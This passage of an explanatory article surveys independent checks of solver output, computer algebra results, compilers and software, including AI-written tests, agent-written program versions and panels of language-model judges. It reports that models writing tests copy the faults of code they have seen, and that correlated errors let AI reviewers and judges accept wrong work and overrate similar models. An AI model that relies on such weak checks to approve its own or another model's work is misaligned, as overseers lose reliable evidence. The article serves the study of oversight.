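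If the encoding had wrongly included 5, 7 and 8 as a triple, the extra clauses could have made the formula unsatisfiable even if a valid division existed. In that case, every solver would have correctly answered "unsatisfiable", and every checker would have accepted the certificate. Leaving out a real triple would have been less dangerous. An "unsatisfiable" answer would still have been right, because adding the missing clauses cannot create a solution, and testing the division against the real triples would have exposed a wrong "satisfiable" answer. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for constraints that are too strong.

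Heule and colleagues kept this risk small by writing the encoding program in 19 lines of C, which a person can check by hand. Faster encodings are usually more complicated. Heule and Scheucher faced this problem in *Happy Ending* (2024), which uses a SAT solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. They started with a simple encoding and improved it in steps that the certificate can justify, so readers have to trust only the simple one.

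Even a simple encoding depends on an argument that turns geometry into true-or-false variables. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) proves this argument in Lean. A mistake in the encoding would make the Lean proof fail, unless the Lean statement of the theorem was wrong too. People still have to check that the solver received the formula used in the Lean proof.

Philipp found a case where this last condition failed. Files for SMT solvers can add a constraint and withdraw it later. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it combined constraints that were not meant to apply together and produced a valid proof that they contradicted each other. The verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because the formula in it was unsatisfiable. A checker can prevent this by reading the original file itself, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

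For Verus, Philipp also checks the last stage of the translation from program to formula. A separate tool recalculates each formula from Verus's intermediate code and compares it with the one Z3 received. In an early version, two programs read the same specially written name differently, which let a false claim pass both the translation check and the certificate check. An independent reviewer found this flaw after the AI agents' own tests had passed. The earlier stages, from Rust to the intermediate code, remain unchecked. Philipp lists three bugs there that let Verus accept a false claim even though Z3's answers are correct.

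### Computer algebra systems

Computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple calculate with exact numbers and formulas. Some of their answers are easy to check. For instance, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. A determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers, has no equally simple check, so people often compare answers from different systems instead.

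Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, found a serious error by checking results in a second system. One of them used Mathematica to look for counterexamples to their conjectures and found several. Another tested these in Maple, where none of them was a counterexample. Mathematica then also produced "counterexamples" to a theorem from 1961, so the error was probably in Mathematica.

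They traced the problem to determinants of matrices of very large integers. For one 14 × 14 matrix, Mathematica gave about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ on the first run and −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ on the second. Maple and a third system, Sage, both gave about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Repeating the calculation would have revealed this error, but not one that produced the same wrong value every time.

Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016), in *Beyond the black box*, describe a bug that made Sage run forever when computing determinants of matrices with 51 to 63 rows. This was less harmful than Mathematica's error, because a stalled program doesn't return a wrong answer. Sage's developers now square a random matrix and test that the determinant of the result is the square of the original determinant. This can expose a wrong value without a second system. *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right* (2014) takes the more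 thorough approach of proving a simple algorithm correct in Isabelle. The resulting program is slower than commercial systems, but it could calculate some of the determinants that had exposed Mathematica's bug.

Comparing systems on a large scale produces many false alarms. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) translated formulas from a standard online reference work into Maple and Mathematica. Of the 4,713 formulas they could translate for Mathematica, the system confirmed 1,235 by algebra and another 784 by calculating both sides at test values. For 1,784, the two sides differed for at least one test value.

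Only a minority of these mismatches were errors in the formulas or in Mathematica. Often the translation had lost a condition, such as a variable having to be positive. Others came from branch cuts, which are conventions for choosing one value when several are possible. For example, Maple gives the inverse cotangent of −1/2 as about 2.03 and Mathematica gives about −1.11. Both are correct, because angles that differ by π have the same cotangent.

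The comparison found real errors, including an incorrect logarithm that Mathematica added to an integral under one setting. An earlier round had found a wrong sign in the reference work. But people had to separate the real errors from many harmless mismatches. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also warn that wrong formulas can pass. They used only ten general test values, chosen to avoid the places where functions behave unusually, and counted the two sides of a formula as equal if they differed by less than 0.001.

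## Programs: second implementations, test oracles and models that err alike

Most programs have nothing like a certificate. A tester can easily generate a million files to test a new compression program, but nobody has written down the correct output for each one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input.

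A crash is usually an obvious failure, but a wrong output may look just like a right one. To find wrong outputs without knowing the right ones, testers can compare the program with a second implementation, check properties that its outputs must have, or use tests from another source, which is now often another AI model.

### Comparing two programs

In differential testing, testers give the same input to several programs that should behave alike and investigate any difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, but if two compilers disagree, at least one is probably wrong.

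Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

The method works only if correct implementations must produce the same result. The C standard does not define the effect of some operations, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that does this. Csmith avoids generating such programs.

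As with the solver bugs, the count leaves out any mistake that all the compilers share.

### Checking properties instead of answers

Testers who don't know the right output for an input may still know how two outputs should be related. A sorting program should return the same list when its input is shuffled, and decompressing a compressed file should return the original. A computer can check millions of such cases without any expected outputs.

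A wrong program can satisfy a property, though. Like the cipher that returned every message unencrypted, a compression program that leaves every file unchanged passes the round-trip test. Testers can catch this fault by giving the program's output to the decompressor from a second implementation, which would fail to read it.

### Tests written by an AI model

AI models make tests easy to produce, but they tend to copy a program's mistakes into its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty Python programs that five models had written, leaving out those with obvious faults. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct reference program passed.

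Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same session as the faulty code. Adding the task description made little difference when a model already had the code, which suggests that it was mostly describing what the code did rather than what it should do.

Tests written from the description alone and tests written by models that had seen the code both ran nearly all the lines. Those written from the description alone often triggered the fault less frequently but detected it more often, probably because models that had seen the code recorded its wrong output as the expected one. Asking those models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not fix this. One model wrote almost twice as many tests when asked to check its work, but still found fewer faults than it did from the description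 alone.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. Reasoning models were especially likely to write tests that matched the buggy behavior.

The simplest remedy is to have a model write the tests in a fresh session, without showing it the code. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, this helped even though the same model wrote both the code and the tests. The tests still missed about three quarters of these fairly difficult faults.

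The program under test can even affect how its own output is judged. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on automatic repairs to the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The test setup used the repaired interpreter to help judge its own output, so a bad repair could affect both the output and the verdict on it.

### What stronger tests revealed

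HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems for measuring how well AI models write code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates more tests for these problems. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus increased the number of tests 81-fold, and models' success rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

Later studies examined repairs to real software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues, or reported problems, from public software projects. An AI agent reads the issue, changes the code and passes if its patch satisfies the project's tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

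Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *SWE-ABS*. They first had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had it write subtly wrong patches that passed all the tests, and new tests to reject those patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

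In one example, the issue asked developers to pass a database password to another program in a particular way. The original test used only the password "secret". Passwords that were not text, such as whole numbers, would have caused an error unless the code converted them first, and 25 patches didn't convert them.

Those patches may not have been wrong, since the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention such passwords. The researchers derived their tests partly from the official fix, so a patch can fail for doing something differently from that fix. They checked all 500 problems by hand and repaired overly strict tests in 53 of them, but some seem to have remained.

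Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 patches to Django, a web framework, that the stronger tests had rejected, and reclassified eight as correct. For each of the other 52, an AI model then judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the patch had failed to provide. It answered yes for six, no for 32 and "unclear" for 14.

If these proportions held for the whole benchmark, about 2% to 7% of passing patches would break a requirement in the issue, rather than 20%. This is a rough estimate from one project and one model's judgement, and maintainers may well want behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. But it shows how a stronger set of tests can reduce false acceptances while adding false rejections.

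Weak tests are a bigger problem when a program searches for a patch that passes. Wu, Feng and colleagues mention an older study in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the repair tools consider more patches sometimes led to fewer correct repairs, because the tools stopped at the first patch that passed.

### Several versions from language models

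Language models can write dozens of versions of a program for much less than teams of programmers would cost. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used 23 models spread across five agent tools and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

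On average, the programs failed on fewer inputs than the students' programs did (387 in a million, compared with 702), and 27 of them never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13.

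This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent tools. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 63% of pairs in the same language and 55% of pairs in different languages. Using different agent tools made a similarly small difference.

Some other failures depended on the oracle. Programs from one Gemini model measured an angle differently from the researchers' reference program. The specification does not require either method, but rounding made their results differ in borderline cases, as it did with the students' cosines.

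A majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs in a million, about a third as many as a single program. For the students' programs, voting reduced failures 19-fold. The other two programs in a group could outvote the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, but voting could not remove the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs.

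Requiring two programs to agree works better than taking a vote. A rough calculation from the overlaps suggests that two randomly chosen programs would both fail on about 50 inputs in a million, seven or eight times fewer than a single program would. For the students' programs, the reduction was 54-fold. Choosing the right agent tool would have worked better still, because none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, but nobody could have known this beforehand.

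*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more problems, mostly with smaller or older models. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The table shows voting's gains as a share of those expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
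|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| All in the same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different models, languages or prompts | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But the best pairing of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum size, which ordinary tests are also most likely to miss.

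Programs can also fail on different inputs because of the same misunderstanding. For one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring where things were.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that has a language model write variants of an existing C program, sometimes in another language, and then proves that the variants behave like the original. Like the different compilers on Boeing's 777, such variants can expose a compiler bug, but they can't expose a mistake in the original program's logic, because the proof guarantees that they share it.

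### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Counting only wrong answers matters because accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

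Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. CAPA is 0 when models agree no more than expected and 1 when they agree completely. If these two models actually agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.28. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

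Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Wrong answer keys may explain some of the shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Such close agreement is a reason to suspect the answer key. When a key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share an error, and this distorts the results most when the models make few real mistakes.

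Shared mistakes can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

### When one model checks another's work

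Researchers often use a language model as a judge, for example to choose the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is just under five here. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download, and the frontier models were among the strongest available.

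| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 frontier, from three companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding weak judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number, but the three best judges were still more accurate on their own. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn against choosing a method only because it is different.

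The three frontier judges from different companies made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each is wrong 8% of the time, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of the pairs, but 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. The second judge therefore catches fewer than four in ten of the first one's mistakes, whereas a second proof checker in the Lean Kernel Arena reduced false acceptances about 17-fold. Wrong labels in the judges' benchmark may exaggerate this difference. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, for which a few wrong labels matter much less.

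*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that more elaborate ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving copies of one model different strategies for solving a problem did not help.

Shared mistakes also bias the verdicts. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that a judge therefore tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

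Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models as code reviewers. The models read each issue and patch and could run their own tests. After the relabelling, the sample had 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest reviewer, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its lowest effort setting and 45% at the highest setting tested, while rejecting only two of the correct ones. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because many of the "wrong" patches did everything the issue asked.

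Running the same reviewer again would probably not have helped. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time and never changed its verdict. Switching to a different model does not always help either. All three models, at every effort setting, accepted three further patches that the stronger tests had rejected, and two of those were still wrong after the relabelling.

Opus also seems to have memorized many of the official fixes during training. In reviews where this memory apparently influenced its verdict, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Those patches may have been harder to judge, but the memory could also be a common cause of errors in writing and reviewing patches. An agent that roughly remembers the developers' fix may write a wrong patch that looks right to a reviewer with the same memory.

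An AI reviewer is still useful for finding faults. Most of the rejections named the defect that the tests had exposed, and a reviewer can support a rejection with an input that makes the program fail, which anyone can run. An acceptance comes with nothing comparable to check, like a solver's "unsatisfiable" without a certificate. If about one in six patches is wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django, then 83% are correct before review, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are correct. That improvement may be worth the price of about 12 cents a review, but an acceptance is not strong evidence that any particular patch is correct.

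### Fuzzing a verified library

A proof and a test can fail for reasons that differ much more than those of two AI reviewers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a blogger's April 2026 test of lean-zip, the AI-built Lean version of zlib. Lean-zip's round-trip theorem covers any data smaller than a gigabyte. The blogger had Claude attack the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically altered inputs.

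The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code had been verified and give up looking for bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers with tools that detect memory errors, completing more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. This testing did not require the correct output for comparison, because crashes and memory errors are bugs whatever the output should be.

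They found two bugs. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no proof covered. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, so an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the recorded size against the actual file.

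The second bug was in the C++ code of Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest such number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit, which can corrupt other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

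The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, in large part because Lean prevents most such errors whether or not anybody proves a theorem about the program. Similarly, Csmith found no bugs in the verified optimization stages of CompCert, the verified C compiler, but did find some in its unverified front end, according to the blog post.

A second kernel would not have found either of lean-zip's bugs, because the round-trip theorem is true and every correct kernel should accept its proof. The table compares a second kernel with other second checks, and the faults in its first and last rows are hypothetical.

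| Fault | Round-trip proof | Second kernel on the same proof | Fuzzing for crashes | Comparison with another ZIP program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompressor silently returns wrong data | Catches it | Helps only if the first kernel accepts a false proof | Misses it | Catches it if a test input triggers it |
| Archive reader trusts a false file size | Misses it | Misses it | Found it | Would probably catch it |
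| Runtime reserves too little memory | Misses it | Misses it | Found it | Catches it if a test input triggers it |
| Compressor and decompressor both use the wrong file format | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

The proof covers every input below the size limit, but it establishes only one property of part of the library. Fuzzing tests the whole running program, including the runtime, but only on some inputs and only for failures that can be recognized without knowing the correct output. A second fuzzer or a second kernel would mostly repeat the work of the first. Comparing lean-zip's output with another ZIP program's would therefore be a better next check, since it could catch a wrong file format that both the proof and the fuzzers would miss.
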